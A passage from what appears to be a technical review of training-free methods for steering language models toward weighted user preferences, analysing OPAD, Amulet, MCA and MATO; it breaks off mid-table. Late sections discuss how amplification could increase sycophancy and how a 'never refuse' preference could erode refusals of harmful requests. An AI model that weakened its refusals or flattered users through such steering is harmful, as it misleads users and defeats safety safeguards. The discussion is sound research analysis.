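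Ideally, the six settings would give six well-spaced points along a Pareto front, each a little funnier and a little less helpful than the one before. Plain prompting and OPAD scored well overall, but their points were unevenly spread, so a user who changed the weight could not count on a matching change in the answer. Luo and colleagues think this happens because a single prompt makes it hard for the model to capture the relative importance of each preference. This is consistent with the argument that the model receives the weights but nothing enforces them. Chang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked for "slightly" or "much" more of one quality.

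The scoring could have exaggerated the unevenness. If the humour model mainly separates jokes from ordinary text, mildly amusing answers might bunch together at one end of its scale even when readers could tell them apart. Methods that train the language model did produce smooth, well-spaced fronts under the same scoring, so intermediate scores were achievable. However, those methods used the same reward models for training, which made it easier for them to reach every part of the scale.

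OPAD has a numerical strength setting, but it applies to the whole prompt, so the user can't adjust the balance between preferences. Raising the setting might make an answer both more helpful and funnier, or it might push the answer further towards whichever preference it already reflected more strongly.

### Why did Amulet come last?

Amulet had the largest gains on single preferences with Llama 3.1 8B, but with four preferences on the same model it averaged 2.92, well below the 3.36 for answers written with no stated preference. Luo and colleagues attribute this to Amulet's "single-objective optimization direction", which they say conflicts with having several aims.

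That explanation does not easily explain OPAD's results. OPAD and Amulet follow the same rule, so both push the probabilities along the joined log ratio. If the direction were the problem, it should have hurt OPAD's results too, but OPAD had the highest average of the four decoding methods on every model.

Amulet's usual settings give a steering strength of 4 to 5, compared with 0.5 or 1 for OPAD. A strength of 2 was already too high for OPAD with long role-playing prompts, and the limit may be just as low with four sentences of preferences.

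Amulet's scores also suggest that it steered too strongly. If its steering direction had favored some preferences at the expense of others, its lowest score should have been unusually far below its average. On Qwen3 8B the difference was 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the plain prompt and 1.32 for answers with no stated preference. Amulet's scores were fairly even but lower than the prompt's, as they would be if strong steering had made the answers worse in general. This comparison is less informative for the smaller models, because scores close to the minimum of 1 have little room to spread out.

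MATO uses the same kind of repeated update, but its settings make the strength level off at about 1. Its better results suggest that the update itself isn't the problem. But MATO also separates the preferences, so those results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the difference in strength.

The two explanations can both be partly true, because pushing harder along a joined direction also magnifies any imbalance in it. But the evidence favours excessive strength as the main cause, if Luo and colleagues kept Amulet's usual settings. Running Amulet on the same requests with its strength reduced to OPAD's level would test this. If its scores then matched OPAD's, the direction could not explain why Amulet came last.

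## Can each preference have its own signal without training?

A program can track several preferences separately by running the model once for each. Every run uses the same question and the same answer so far but a different preference, so each preference gets its own next-token distribution. The two-context version of Context Steering in He and colleagues' appendix already handled trade-offs between preferences, as did MCA (Multi-objective Contrastive Alignment), which came out a year before MATO. Luo and colleagues overlook both when they describe earlier training-free methods as unable to handle such trade-offs.

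### Expert and adversarial prompts

In MCA, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, give each preference a pair of prompts. The expert prompt asks for as much of a quality as possible, and the adversarial prompt asks for the opposite. The program runs the model with each prompt, divides one probability by the other, and adds up the ratios for all the preferences:

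q(a) ∝ Σ w_k · p_k⁺(a) / p_k⁻(a)

Here p_k⁺ and p_k⁻ are the next-token distributions under the expert and adversarial prompts for preference k, and w_k is the user's weight for it. The program also applies contrastive decoding's plausibility cut-off of one tenth to the probabilities under the expert prompt.

Apart from the cut-off, the formula does not account for how likely a token is. Suppose one word has an 80% chance under both prompts, and another has a 10% chance under the expert prompt and 5% under the adversarial one. Their ratios are 1 and 2, so MCA picks the second word twice as often as the first.

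Adding the ratios also lets a high ratio for one preference outweigh a low ratio for another. Suppose "cheerful" and "concise" have equal weight, and "Whee" has a ratio of 9 for the first and one ninth for the second. Its weighted total is 4.6, which beats a word with a ratio of 2 for both. Multiplying the ratios, which is the same as adding log ratios, would give "Whee" a score of 1 because the two effects cancel.

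Fu and colleagues generate the prompts automatically. They start with four answers to a question and score them with a reward model. A commercial language model then writes more answers like the best two and more like the worst two, and the program keeps the two with the highest scores and the two with the lowest. After three rounds, the commercial model compares the best and worst answers and writes an instruction that would encourage one or the other. They stopped at three rounds because the helpfulness scores had begun to correlate with the length of the answers.

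This procedure needs trained reward models, so MCA is not strictly training-free, although the decoding would work just as well with handwritten prompts. The resulting signals also overlap. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants, all three qualities share one adversarial prompt for curt, harmful and monotonous answers. The expert prompt for humour begins with a request for "safe and harmless answers", so giving humour more weight also strengthens harmlessness.

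### MCA's trade-off curves

Fu and colleagues first tested one quality at a time on two small models from 2023, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B. The table shows average reward-model scores on HH-RLHF without and with MCA. The scores have no fixed range, so only the differences between them have meaning.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.43 → 1.76 | −0.53 → −0.20 |
| Phi-2 after PPO training | 1.85 → 1.95 | −0.41 → 0.15 |
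| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 1.03 | −0.17 → −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B after PPO training | 2.68 → 2.86 | 2.77 → 2.80 |

MCA added little to the PPO-trained Llama, which already scored far higher than the other models. On a second dataset, MCA lowered that model's helpfulness score from 2.18 to 2.05.

With two qualities, changing the weights turned the model's single point on the graph into a curve, along which helpfulness rose as harmlessness or humour fell. Mixing only the expert prompts, without the adversarial ones, gave a curve that lay entirely inside MCA's, so the contrast improved results beyond what the expert prompts achieved alone. But Fu and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative for a user, one prompt that states both preferences.

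A point at the end of such a curve can correspond to a useless answer. In one example about an ice pick, weights of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness produced only "Hi there." The reward models scored this answer 1.91 for harmlessness and −2.34 for helpfulness. It fits the weights, but few users who care mostly about safety would want it.

### When separate signals add up to the joint one

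Separate log ratios would be easiest to use if they added up to the log ratio of the joined prompt. Neither Fu's team nor Luo's says when this happens, but Bayes' rule gives a condition. For two preferences,

d(joined) = d_1 + d_2 + s + constant

s = log( P(c_1 and c_2) / ( P(c_1) · P(c_2) ) )

Each P is the probability that the user stated the preference, given the text so far and the candidate token. The constant is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. The term s measures how strongly the two preferences are associated given the text. It is zero for every token if the preferences are conditionally independent, meaning that once the text is known, learning one preference doesn't change the probability of the other. The separate signals then add up exactly, assuming the model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

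Many real preferences are not independent in this way. In the box example, "I am a toddler" doubled the probability of "shove". If "use simple words" also doubled it, adding the log ratios would quadruple the probability. A model given both sentences would probably do little more than double it, because the second sentence mostly repeats the first. With "concise" and "for an expert", the sum may be too small. Either preference alone might make a bare equation slightly more likely, while both together might make it much more likely.

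Separate signals therefore lose what the model knows about how preferences combine, and a joined prompt keeps it. MATO uses both.

### How MATO chooses a token

MATO compares each preference with no preference, rather than with its opposite. For every new token, the program runs the model once without any preference (p_0), once with all the preferences together (p_c), and once with each preference alone (p_k), so four preferences take six runs per token.

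The program next estimates how well the answer has served each preference so far. It adds up the preference's log ratios over the tokens already written:

R_k = sum of d_k over the answer so far

Luo and colleagues also multiply this by a scaling factor β, which we set to 1 here. A high R_k means the text so far looks as though preference k was in the prompt.

The program then shifts weight towards the preferences with low scores:

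w_k* = w_k · exp( −R_k / τ ) / (the sum of the same expression over all preferences)

The setting τ controls how far the weights can move from the user's own. Luo and colleagues derive this formula from a game against an imaginary opponent, who picks the weights that make the total score as low as possible but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the user's weights. The opponent does best by putting more weight on the preferences the answer has neglected, and the program uses those weights to choose the next token.

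Suppose the user wants a cheerful, concise answer, with equal weights on the two preferences, and the scores so far are 3 for "cheerful" and 1 for "concise". At τ = 1, the default, the factors are e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. The new weights are 0.12 for "cheerful" and 0.88 for "concise", so "concise" will have much more influence on the next few words.

The program merges the runs into one distribution:

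π′(a) ∝ p_c(a) · Π p_k(a)^(w_k*)

The symbol Π denotes the product of the terms for all the preferences. Luo and colleagues include p_c as an anchor to keep the text coherent. The prompt for p_c lists the preferences with the user's original weights and stays the same throughout the answer.

Finally, the program applies Amulet's repeated update 80 times, starting from π′ instead of p_c. As with Amulet, the loop reduces to a single step. At MATO's settings that step is

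log q = log π′ + 0.93 · ( log π′ − log p_0 ) + constant

The program draws a token from q, adds it to the answer, and repeats the whole procedure for the next one.

### Balance against the user's weights

The reweighting formula doesn't distinguish between a preference that the answer has neglected by accident and one that the user cares little about. If the scores are still 3 and 1, but the user gave "cheerful" a weight of 0.9 and "concise" 0.1, the new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The program now treats the two almost equally, although the user asked for cheerfulness to count nine times as much. If the scores were 6 and 2, the weight on "cheerful" would drop to 0.14.

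Over a long answer, the user's weights mostly determine how far one score gets ahead of the other, rather than how fast each keeps growing. Suppose the two scores grow at the same pace whenever the program weights them equally. With starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1, "cheerful" pulls ahead until its lead reaches log 9, or about 2.2. The adjusted weights are then equal, so the lead would stay at 2.2 whether the answer had 100 tokens or 1,000. Three or four words like "shove" would be enough to build that lead.

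One of Luo and colleagues' examples looks much like this. When giving evidence had a weight of 0.2 and discussing implications had a weight of 0.8, the implications score moved ahead early and stayed ahead. The effect should be milder in practice than in the idealised case, because the anchor prompt still states the user's weights in words.

Some users would welcome this behaviour. A person who gives humour a weight of 0.1 may want one joke and be annoyed to get none. But someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 presumably doesn't want the program to sacrifice accuracy because the answer has been accurate so far. A higher τ keeps the weights closer to the user's, but lets a neglected preference stay neglected.

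The same conflict arises in training. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on a separate set of human comparisons for each goal. Each set gives a direction for changing the model's parameters. Their method, RACO, averages these directions using the weight the user gives each goal, then adds a correction for whichever goal is making the least progress. They found that the correction could move too far towards a goal the user cared less about, so they cap each goal's share of the correction at the user's weight for that goal. If the user's weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the uncapped shares are 0.2 and 0.8, RACO uses 0.2 and 0.1.

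MATO couldn't use this cap as is. Its adjusted weights replace the user's and have to sum to 1, so if no weight could exceed the one the user set, none could change. RACO avoids this problem because it adds the correction to a direction that already follows the user's weights.

### A hidden change of temperature

The merged distribution counts the model's ordinary next-word probabilities twice, a side effect that Luo and colleagues don't discuss. It multiplies two full distributions, the anchor and the weighted product of the separate runs, and each already includes those probabilities. The repeated update raises the count to nearly three, because q contains p_0 to the power 2.93.

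Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and none of the preferences affects them. A method that only steered would leave these probabilities unchanged. MATO's merged distribution changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%, and the update then changes them to 88%, 12% and less than 1%. Together, the two steps have the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.34.

With this effect set aside, the formula also gives MATO's steering strength. With a single preference, MATO matches the common rule at a strength of γ = 0.32, sampled at a temperature of 0.34. With four equally weighted and conditionally independent preferences, the strength before reweighting is −0.18, slightly weaker than an ordinary prompt. If the original methods ran at a temperature of 1, some of MATO's advantage could come from sampling fewer unlikely words, especially on small models, which go wrong more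 easily.

Luo and colleagues do not give the temperature they used for any method in their main comparison, so it's unclear whether they adjusted the other methods to match MATO's sharpening. In a separate test, lowering MATO's sampling temperature from 1 to 0, which makes sampling less random, raised its average surrogate reward, the quantity these methods try to maximise, from 0.298 to 0.331. If every method always took the most likely token, the sharpening would make no difference, and MATO's gains would have to come from the separate signals and the reweighting. Running the preference prompt and OPAD at a temperature of about 0.3 would settle whether sharpening contributes to MATO's gains. Taking the square root of the merged distribution before the update would also remove most of the sharpening.

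### How much MATO gains over OPAD

After MATO, OPAD was the strongest training-free method on the four-preference Multifaceted benchmark. The table shows how much higher MATO scored than OPAD, out of 5, on average and on the preference each answer met least well ("lowest").

| Model | Average, GPT-4o | Lowest, GPT-4o | Average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lowest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
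| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.02 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.06 | +0.10 | not tested | not tested |

MATO never scored below OPAD. With GPT-4o as the judge, its gain on the worst-served preference was always larger than its gain on the average, as should happen with a method that shifts weight towards neglected preferences.

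But most of the differences are tiny. The only large one is on Llama 3.2 1B, where OPAD had done worse than a plain prompt on both measures. That difference almost disappears with the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave MATO an average of 2.64 and the plain prompt 2.62. Luo and colleagues give no error margins because, they say, a fixed random seed makes their results deterministic. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with another seed or set of requests.

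Individual answers can differ much more than the averages do. For the trip to Okinawa, GPT-4o gave MATO's answer a score of 4 on all four preferences, while OPAD's answer did well only on style. MATO's answer recommended a bamboo forest, the old town and a basket-making workshop, and explained how these supported the local community.

The gains are clearer when there are more preferences. These are the average scores per preference.

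| Number of preferences | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 3.15 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

A likely reason is that each MATO run is given only one preference. Models follow a single instruction much more reliably than a long list, so the separate signals can preserve preferences that the joined prompt has lost. Even so, an average of 3.15 with ten preferences is worse than OPAD's result with six. Luo and colleagues advise that with two to four preferences, a plain prompt may be better when speed matters.

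### Which parts of MATO help?

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn on Qwen3 0.6B, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Version | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Fixed weights | 2.88 | 1.80 |
| No repeated update | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Fixed weights and no repeated update | 2.73 | 1.62 |

The last version has separate signals but neither reweights nor amplifies them. It scored about the same as a plain prompt did on the full benchmark, 2.78 and 1.64. Giving each preference its own signal therefore seems to help little on its own.

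The scores in this table may not be precise enough to rank the method's parts. Luo and colleagues say they ran the ablation on a subset of the requests, yet the full method's scores are identical to its scores on all 945. If they copied that row from the main results, the table compares scores from different sets of requests. On another subset of 100, the same method averaged 2.76, which is 0.23 below its score in the table. That difference is about twice the apparent benefit of reweighting.

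The 100-request test compared three ways of combining the log ratios. Adding them up, as MATO normally does, gave an average score of 2.76 and a lowest score of 1.87. Taking their mean gave 2.85 and 1.83, and a moving average that favours recent tokens gave 2.88 and 1.90.

This result raises a doubt about reweighting that Luo and colleagues don't mention. The sum of the log ratios over an answer can reach several points, but their mean stays near the size of a single token's log ratio, usually a few tenths. If τ remained at 1, a gap of 0.2 between two means would move equal weights only to 0.45 and 0.55. Yet the mean and the moving average, which barely adjusted the weights, both scored higher on average than the sum, which adjusted them a lot. On the worst-served preference, the moving average did slightly better than the sum and the mean slightly worse. With only 100 requests, these differences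 could be due to chance, but they give little support to the stronger reweighting.

Luo and colleagues also report that 80 iterations of the update work best. According to their formula, going from 40 to 80 iterations raises the multiplier in the final step only from 0.91 to 0.93, so a real peak at 80 is unlikely.

### Can the scores tell which preference is neglected?

Reweighting only helps if a low score means the answer has neglected a preference. To check this, Luo and colleagues compared the scores with ratings from the two LLM judges on Qwen3 0.6B and 8B. The scores put the preferences in the same order as the judges did 66% to 72% of the time, and correctly identified the best-served and worst-served ones 76% to 83% of the time.

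Whether 66% to 72% is good depends on what counted as correct. Random guessing would get the exact order of four preferences about 4% of the time and the order of two half the time. The third measure, the probability that a preference the judge rated higher also has the higher score, is easier to interpret. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, where 0.5 would be chance. The scores clearly contain some information about which preference an answer serves better, but they will often be wrong.

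The wording around a preference made little difference. When Luo and colleagues rearranged the prompt template, the ranking of the scores stayed the same in 91% to 94% of cases. They kept the description of each preference word for word, though, so the result doesn't show what happens when users phrase the same preference differently.

They concede there is no evidence that the scores are calibrated across preferences, so a score of 2 may not represent the same degree of satisfaction for each one. One reason for doubt is that the reward identity behind the log ratio includes a constant that differs between preferences. This constant cancels when a program compares two answers on one preference, but not when it compares scores across preferences.

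Cheerfulness shows up in many words, and every exclamation can add to its score, but conciseness shows up mostly in what the answer leaves out and when it stops. A short, cheerful answer may therefore score high on cheerfulness but low on conciseness until its last token, and MATO would keep steering toward brevity even though the answer is already brief.

Preferences that the model already satisfies by default cause a worse problem. If the user asks for correct grammar, the prompt changes almost nothing, so the score stays near zero however good the grammar is. If cheerfulness scores 3, weights that started equal would become 0.95 for grammar and 0.05 for cheerfulness. The grammar run is almost identical to p_0, so the separate signal for cheerfulness would almost disappear. Subtracting each preference's typical score on well-suited answers might correct this, but someone would first have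 to collect such answers.

### How trained methods compare

Methods that train a model for several goals at once also let users choose how much weight each goal gets. They differ mainly in how many models they train and where they apply those weights.

| Method | What it trains | How the user's weights enter |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | a separate model for each setting of the weights | as the mix of rewards during training |
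| Rewards-in-Context | one model, by supervised learning | as target scores in the prompt |
| Multi-objective decoding | one model for each goal | as exponents when it multiplies the models' distributions |
| MAESTRO | one model, by reinforcement learning | as percentages in the prompt |

The method closest to MATO is multi-objective decoding, introduced by Ruizhe Shi and co-workers in 2024. Luo and colleagues cite a different paper for it. It uses the same weighted product, but with a trained model for each goal instead of a prompted one. The formula for the RLHF optimum justifies the product. A model that is optimal for its own reward r_k has a distribution proportional to p_ref · exp(r_k / β). Raising each distribution to the power w_k and multiplying them gives p_ref · exp(Σ w_k r_k / β), the optimum for the weighted reward. This is exact for whole answers and approximate for single tokens.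 The justification is weaker for MATO because a prompted model isn't the optimum for any particular reward.

RMOD, a method from 2026, is closer to MATO's reweighting. It keeps the language model frozen and searches during decoding for the weights that give the best result for the worst-served goal. However, it needs a trained reward model for each goal.

Luo and colleagues also included MATO in their test of the balance between helpfulness and humour. They trained Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF with the first three methods in the table, which gave smooth, evenly spaced Pareto fronts. MATO's front was much better than those of the plain prompt and OPAD, and its overall scores were higher than those of the trained methods. This is the best evidence that separate signals give users more control, but the test didn't include a version of MATO with fixed weights, so it can't show whether reweighting helps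 or hinders that control.

The trained methods may have scored badly for reasons unrelated to how they handle weights. Luo and colleagues suspect a mismatch between training and test data. In one example, the request was for a story about nuclear physics, with a weight of 0.7 on humour. The MORLHF model generated a reply expressing doubt about whether it should write one, then repeated itself. Rewards-in-Context generated an offer to talk about the Big Bang, while MATO produced a story about a Dr. Atom who tries to power his neighbourhood with breakfast cereal. Rewards-in-Context is trained on the answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset from 2022, which could easily make Qwen3 8B a worse writer.

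Newer training methods may be harder to beat. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train MAESTRO on prompts that begin with weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reward the model according to those weights. The model thus learns what the weights mean, which prompting alone does not ensure. Training repeatedly shifts its focus to the weights the model currently handles worst. This helps because the best fixed choice of weights depends on the preferences involved. Training mostly on balanced weights was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

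On Llama 2 7B, MAESTRO matched or beat MORLHF on conversations with an assistant, even though MORLHF trained a separate model for each of eleven weight settings. Lee and colleagues then scored the same answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that it had overfit to particular reward models. Luo and colleagues make a similar criticism of the trained methods they tested.

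Lee and colleagues did not compare MAESTRO with MATO or any other training-free decoding method, so it isn't known which gives better control on the same model. Training-free methods have the advantage that a user can invent a preference on the spot, but MAESTRO may also have some of this flexibility. When Lee and colleagues changed only the opening of the prompt to name a pair of goals that the model had not trained on together, its answers still covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's. The goals in both pairs came from a set of just three, though, so this test was much narrower than letting a user ask for something like a physics lesson with toy cars.

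## What do these methods cost, and what do they damage?

### How much slower is each answer?

A preference prompt adds little time because the model processes its whole input at once before it starts to write. Writing takes longer because, for each new token, the computer has to fetch the model's weights from memory and run a full calculation, called a forward pass. Context Steering, Linear Alignment, OPAD and Amulet do both steps twice for each token.

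Zhu and colleagues measured OPAD's speed and memory use on two A800 GPUs. Vicuna 7B took 0.037 seconds per token normally and 0.073 with OPAD, and the times for Mistral 7B were almost the same. Peak memory stayed at about 14 GB, because the weights take up most of it and both of OPAD's passes use the same copy.

Amulet also makes two passes, but Luo and colleagues timed it at 0.15 seconds per token, versus 0.10 for OPAD. The extra 0.05 seconds probably comes from Amulet's repeated updates, whose overhead Zhang and colleagues call negligible. Replacing these updates with the equivalent single step could avoid the extra time without changing the answers.

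MATO adds a pass for each preference, so two preferences take four passes and ten take twelve. The table shows the seconds per token that Luo and colleagues measured.

| Number of preferences | Preference prompt | OPAD | MATO, one pass at a time | MATO, passes in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
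| 10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

With ten preferences, a 500-token answer would take 30 seconds with a prompt, 280 seconds with MATO running one pass at a time, and 75 seconds with MATO running in parallel.

Training a model takes much more time upfront but makes every answer faster to generate. Luo and colleagues spent 144 hours training MORLHF's separate models and 3.4 hours training Rewards-in-Context. Both then generated text at 0.05 seconds per token, while MATO took 0.16 seconds with two preferences. If training and generation used the same hardware, MATO's extra time would equal MORLHF's training time after about 4.7 million tokens, and that of Rewards-in-Context after about 110,000 tokens, or some 220 answers of 500 tokens. Training can therefore soon save time overall when many people share a preference, but it hardly ever does when a single user holds one for an afternoon.

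### What parallel running uses up

Running several inputs in parallel is faster because the computer fetches the weights once and applies them to every input. A GPU serving one person spends much of its time waiting for weights, so it has spare capacity for more inputs. On a busy server, that capacity would go to other users, so running twelve inputs for one answer can displace answers for up to eleven of them. The provider then needs more GPUs, even though the person reading the answer notices only a short delay.

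Each input also needs its own cache, a store of intermediate results that avoids reprocessing the whole text at every token. Luo and colleagues give no memory figures for MATO, but one can estimate them from a model's design. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 0.13 MB of cache per token at the usual precision. For a text of 1,000 tokens, twelve inputs would need 1.6 GB, which is small compared with the 16 GB of weights. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, they would need about 157 GB, which is more than fits on a single A100, the type of GPU that Luo and colleagues used. Putting the preference after the conversation would save most of this memory, because the inputs could share the cache for everything before it.

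Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a much larger overhead for OPAD than Zhu and colleagues. He rewrote the program to handle many questions at once and tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model. The test took 5.4 hours with OPAD and 1.4 hours with ordinary decoding, and memory per question rose from 1.3 to 7.2 GB. Halloran was promoting a competing method, and much of the extra memory may come from how he adapted the program, since a second input should only roughly double the cache and the extra lists of probabilities for one position take up only a few megabytes.

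He also could not get OPAD to run on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Decoding methods change the code that picks tokens, so they can break in ways that a prompt cannot.

### Who can get the probabilities?

To implement these methods fully, a program needs the probability of every token under both inputs and must pick each token itself. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but commercial services usually give less access.

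OpenAI's interface returns log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted a working request for all 20 from GPT-4.1 nano, a non-reasoning model. Reasoning models are more restricted. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained log probabilities from those two models by turning reasoning off. These posts cover OpenAI models up to GPT-5.3, so newer models and other companies' services may have different rules.

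A rough version of steering needs only the 20 most likely tokens under the prompted input and the 20 most likely under the unprompted one. The program could consider only tokens on the prompted list, which would also exclude most nonsense. Some of these would be missing from the unprompted list, so their log ratios would be unknown. The program could assume that each missing token was as likely as the twentieth on that list, but this would underestimate how much the preference had raised that token's probability.

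The larger obstacle is that the program must choose one token at a time, then send the input and the answer so far in two new requests. A 500-token answer to a 300-token input takes 1,000 requests and about 550,000 input tokens, compared with one request and 300 input tokens for an ordinary answer. The service must also let the program continue a partly written answer.

| Access | What the user can do |
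|---|---|
| Chat window | State the preference in the prompt |
| Commercial interface without probabilities | Use a prompt, or request several answers and pick one |
| Commercial interface with the top 20 tokens | Approximate steering, slowly and at high cost |
| Open model on owned or rented hardware | Use any of the methods |

A company that runs a closed model has the model's full output distribution and could offer users a setting for steering strength. Without such a setting, someone who turns off a model's reasoning to steer it will probably lose more than they gain on a difficult question.

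### Fluent answers that help less

An answer can follow a preference closely and still fail to answer the question. To check for this, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer out of 5 on how well it met the original request, separately from the preferences.

| Method | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 2.88 | 2.97 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
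| Preference prompt | 2.85 | 2.98 | 4.28 | 4.06 |
| OPAD | 2.75 | 2.72 | 4.14 | 3.58 |
| MATO | 2.86 | 3.03 | 4.33 | 4.11 |

Stating the preferences in the prompt barely reduced helpfulness, while OPAD lowered it on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, OPAD scored 0.48 points lower on helpfulness than the prompt did and raised the average preference score by only 0.06, which is a poor trade for most users. Luo and colleagues did not report this test for Context Steering or Amulet, which followed the preferences less well than OPAD.

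MATO and the prompt probably perform equally well, since their scores are close. According to its formula, MATO with four unrelated preferences steers about as gently as an ordinary prompt and favours likely tokens, which may protect the content of its answers.

Zhu and colleagues reported that OPAD's text was more fluent than that of any other method they compared. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 12.5 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing evenly among 12.5 tokens. With GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, perplexity was 12.5 for OPAD, 14.4 for a plain prompt and 27.0 for Self-CD. OPAD's answers contained about as many different word pairs as the plain prompt's, so repetition does not explain its low score.

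The two findings are compatible because predictable wording scores well on perplexity whether or not the text does what the user asked. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a sentence using the words bench, kid, line, ride and sit, and one of the preferences was vivid imagery. Under OPAD, the model strung the five words together and called the result "a vivid description that paints a clear picture". The added words are fluent and are good evidence that the prompt asked for vividness, but the model still didn't write a proper sentence or describe a scene.

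The tests also amplified different kinds of prompts. Zhu and colleagues' perplexity test used a prompt for qualities such as helpfulness, so amplifying it could improve the answer to the original request. Luo and colleagues used prompts for four separate qualities, such as style and level of expertise, and amplifying these can make an answer follow the request less closely.

Halloran's results for OPAD are much worse. He tested five versions of Llama 3 8B that differed in their training. On AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and one version of the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores answers to two-part questions, including some on maths and coding. The table shows the average results across the five models.

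| Test | Without steering | OPAD |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, wins | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

In Halloran's tests, OPAD lowered all fifteen underlying scores. Zhu and colleagues had found that OPAD matched or beat unsteered answers on general requests, so such a large drop suggests that the steering strength was unsuitable or the adapted program had a fault. Halloran also doesn't report scores for a plain prompt with the same instructions, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from amplifying them. His results are better evidence that OPAD is easy to get wrong than that the rule itself does this much damage.

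### Facts and reasoning

There is less evidence on whether steering makes answers less accurate, and the results vary by task. Context Steering only slightly lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. Linear Alignment lowered Mistral's score on a reading test but not on school mathematics, and classifier-free guidance at a strength of 1 made a small model worse at Python exercises.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate the risk, because the model only has to get one choice right. In a long calculation, a single wrong digit can make everything after it wrong. If steering added a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. This example is pessimistic, because most tokens in an explanation are not critical and a model can sometimes correct itself. Halloran ran OPAD on two models that reason before answering,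 but he reports only refusals and compute use for them.

Zhang and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common false answers, in their main test of Amulet. But they scored the answers for qualities such as creativity, not for truth, so some of Amulet's large gain for "creative" on these questions could come from false answers.

One possible safeguard is to let the model reason without steering and apply the preference only while it writes the final answer. This would keep the amplified preference out of the calculation, though the preference could still distort how the answer presents the result. The program would need an open reasoning model, because it has to detect where the reasoning ends.

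### Flattery and agreement

Zhang and colleagues included "sycophantic" among the eight preferences they used to test Amulet. On Mistral 7B, the average reward-model score for this preference rose from 0.35 with a plain prompt to 0.52 with Linear Alignment and 0.55 with Amulet. Amulet's gain of 0.20 was its largest on that model, followed by 0.07 for "creative".

One possible reason is that flattery often takes the form of individual words of praise, which are easy to detect with the log ratio. But the reward model measures how well an answer follows instructions, so the result shows only that the methods can amplify flattery on request. It doesn't show that they make a model agree with a user's mistakes.

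Flattery that comes with a more reasonable request is a greater risk than flattery the user asked for and may be happy to get. Someone who shows a model a business plan and asks it to be supportive wants a kind tone, but may also want to be told if the plan will lose money. If "be supportive" makes "This is a great idea" more likely, amplifying the prompt's effect will make it more likely still. Prompts already change qualities that nobody asked to change, and the log ratio does not separate those changes from the intended ones.

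The same applies to facts that users state about themselves. Context Steering's answer about a police officer chasing a Black user shows that amplification can bring out a stereotype that did not appear with an ordinary prompt. Less offensive cases could be common, such as a nurse who gets answers set in a hospital whatever she asks. Users see only the steered answer, so they may not realise how much a passing remark has changed it.

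No published study seems to have measured whether these decoding methods make models agree more with false claims. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving a model a user's mistaken belief and a preference such as "be supportive", raising the steering strength in steps, and counting how often the answer endorses the mistake. Repeating the test with correct beliefs would show whether the model had become more agreeable or just less accurate.

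### Harmful preferences and safety principles

A harmful request appears in both inputs, so the log ratio measures only what the preference text adds and does not amplify the request just because it is harmful. The danger is in preferences that weaken refusals. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 5% of the time, and the added text "never refuse" raises this to 20%. If the first token determines whether the model complies, a steering strength of 1 would raise compliance to 54%, and a strength of 2 to 85%. These numbers are invented, and the main papers on these methods do not appear to report a test of this kind.

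Conversely, a principle that tells the model to refuse makes refusals more likely, and amplification can strengthen that effect. Halloran tested this with 115 harmful requests in polite, ordinary language. He compared OPAD with his own method, which finds the stored good and bad responses closest to the request and adds them to the prompt as examples. The table shows how often each model refused.

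| Model | Unmodified | OPAD | Halloran's method |
|---|---|---|---|
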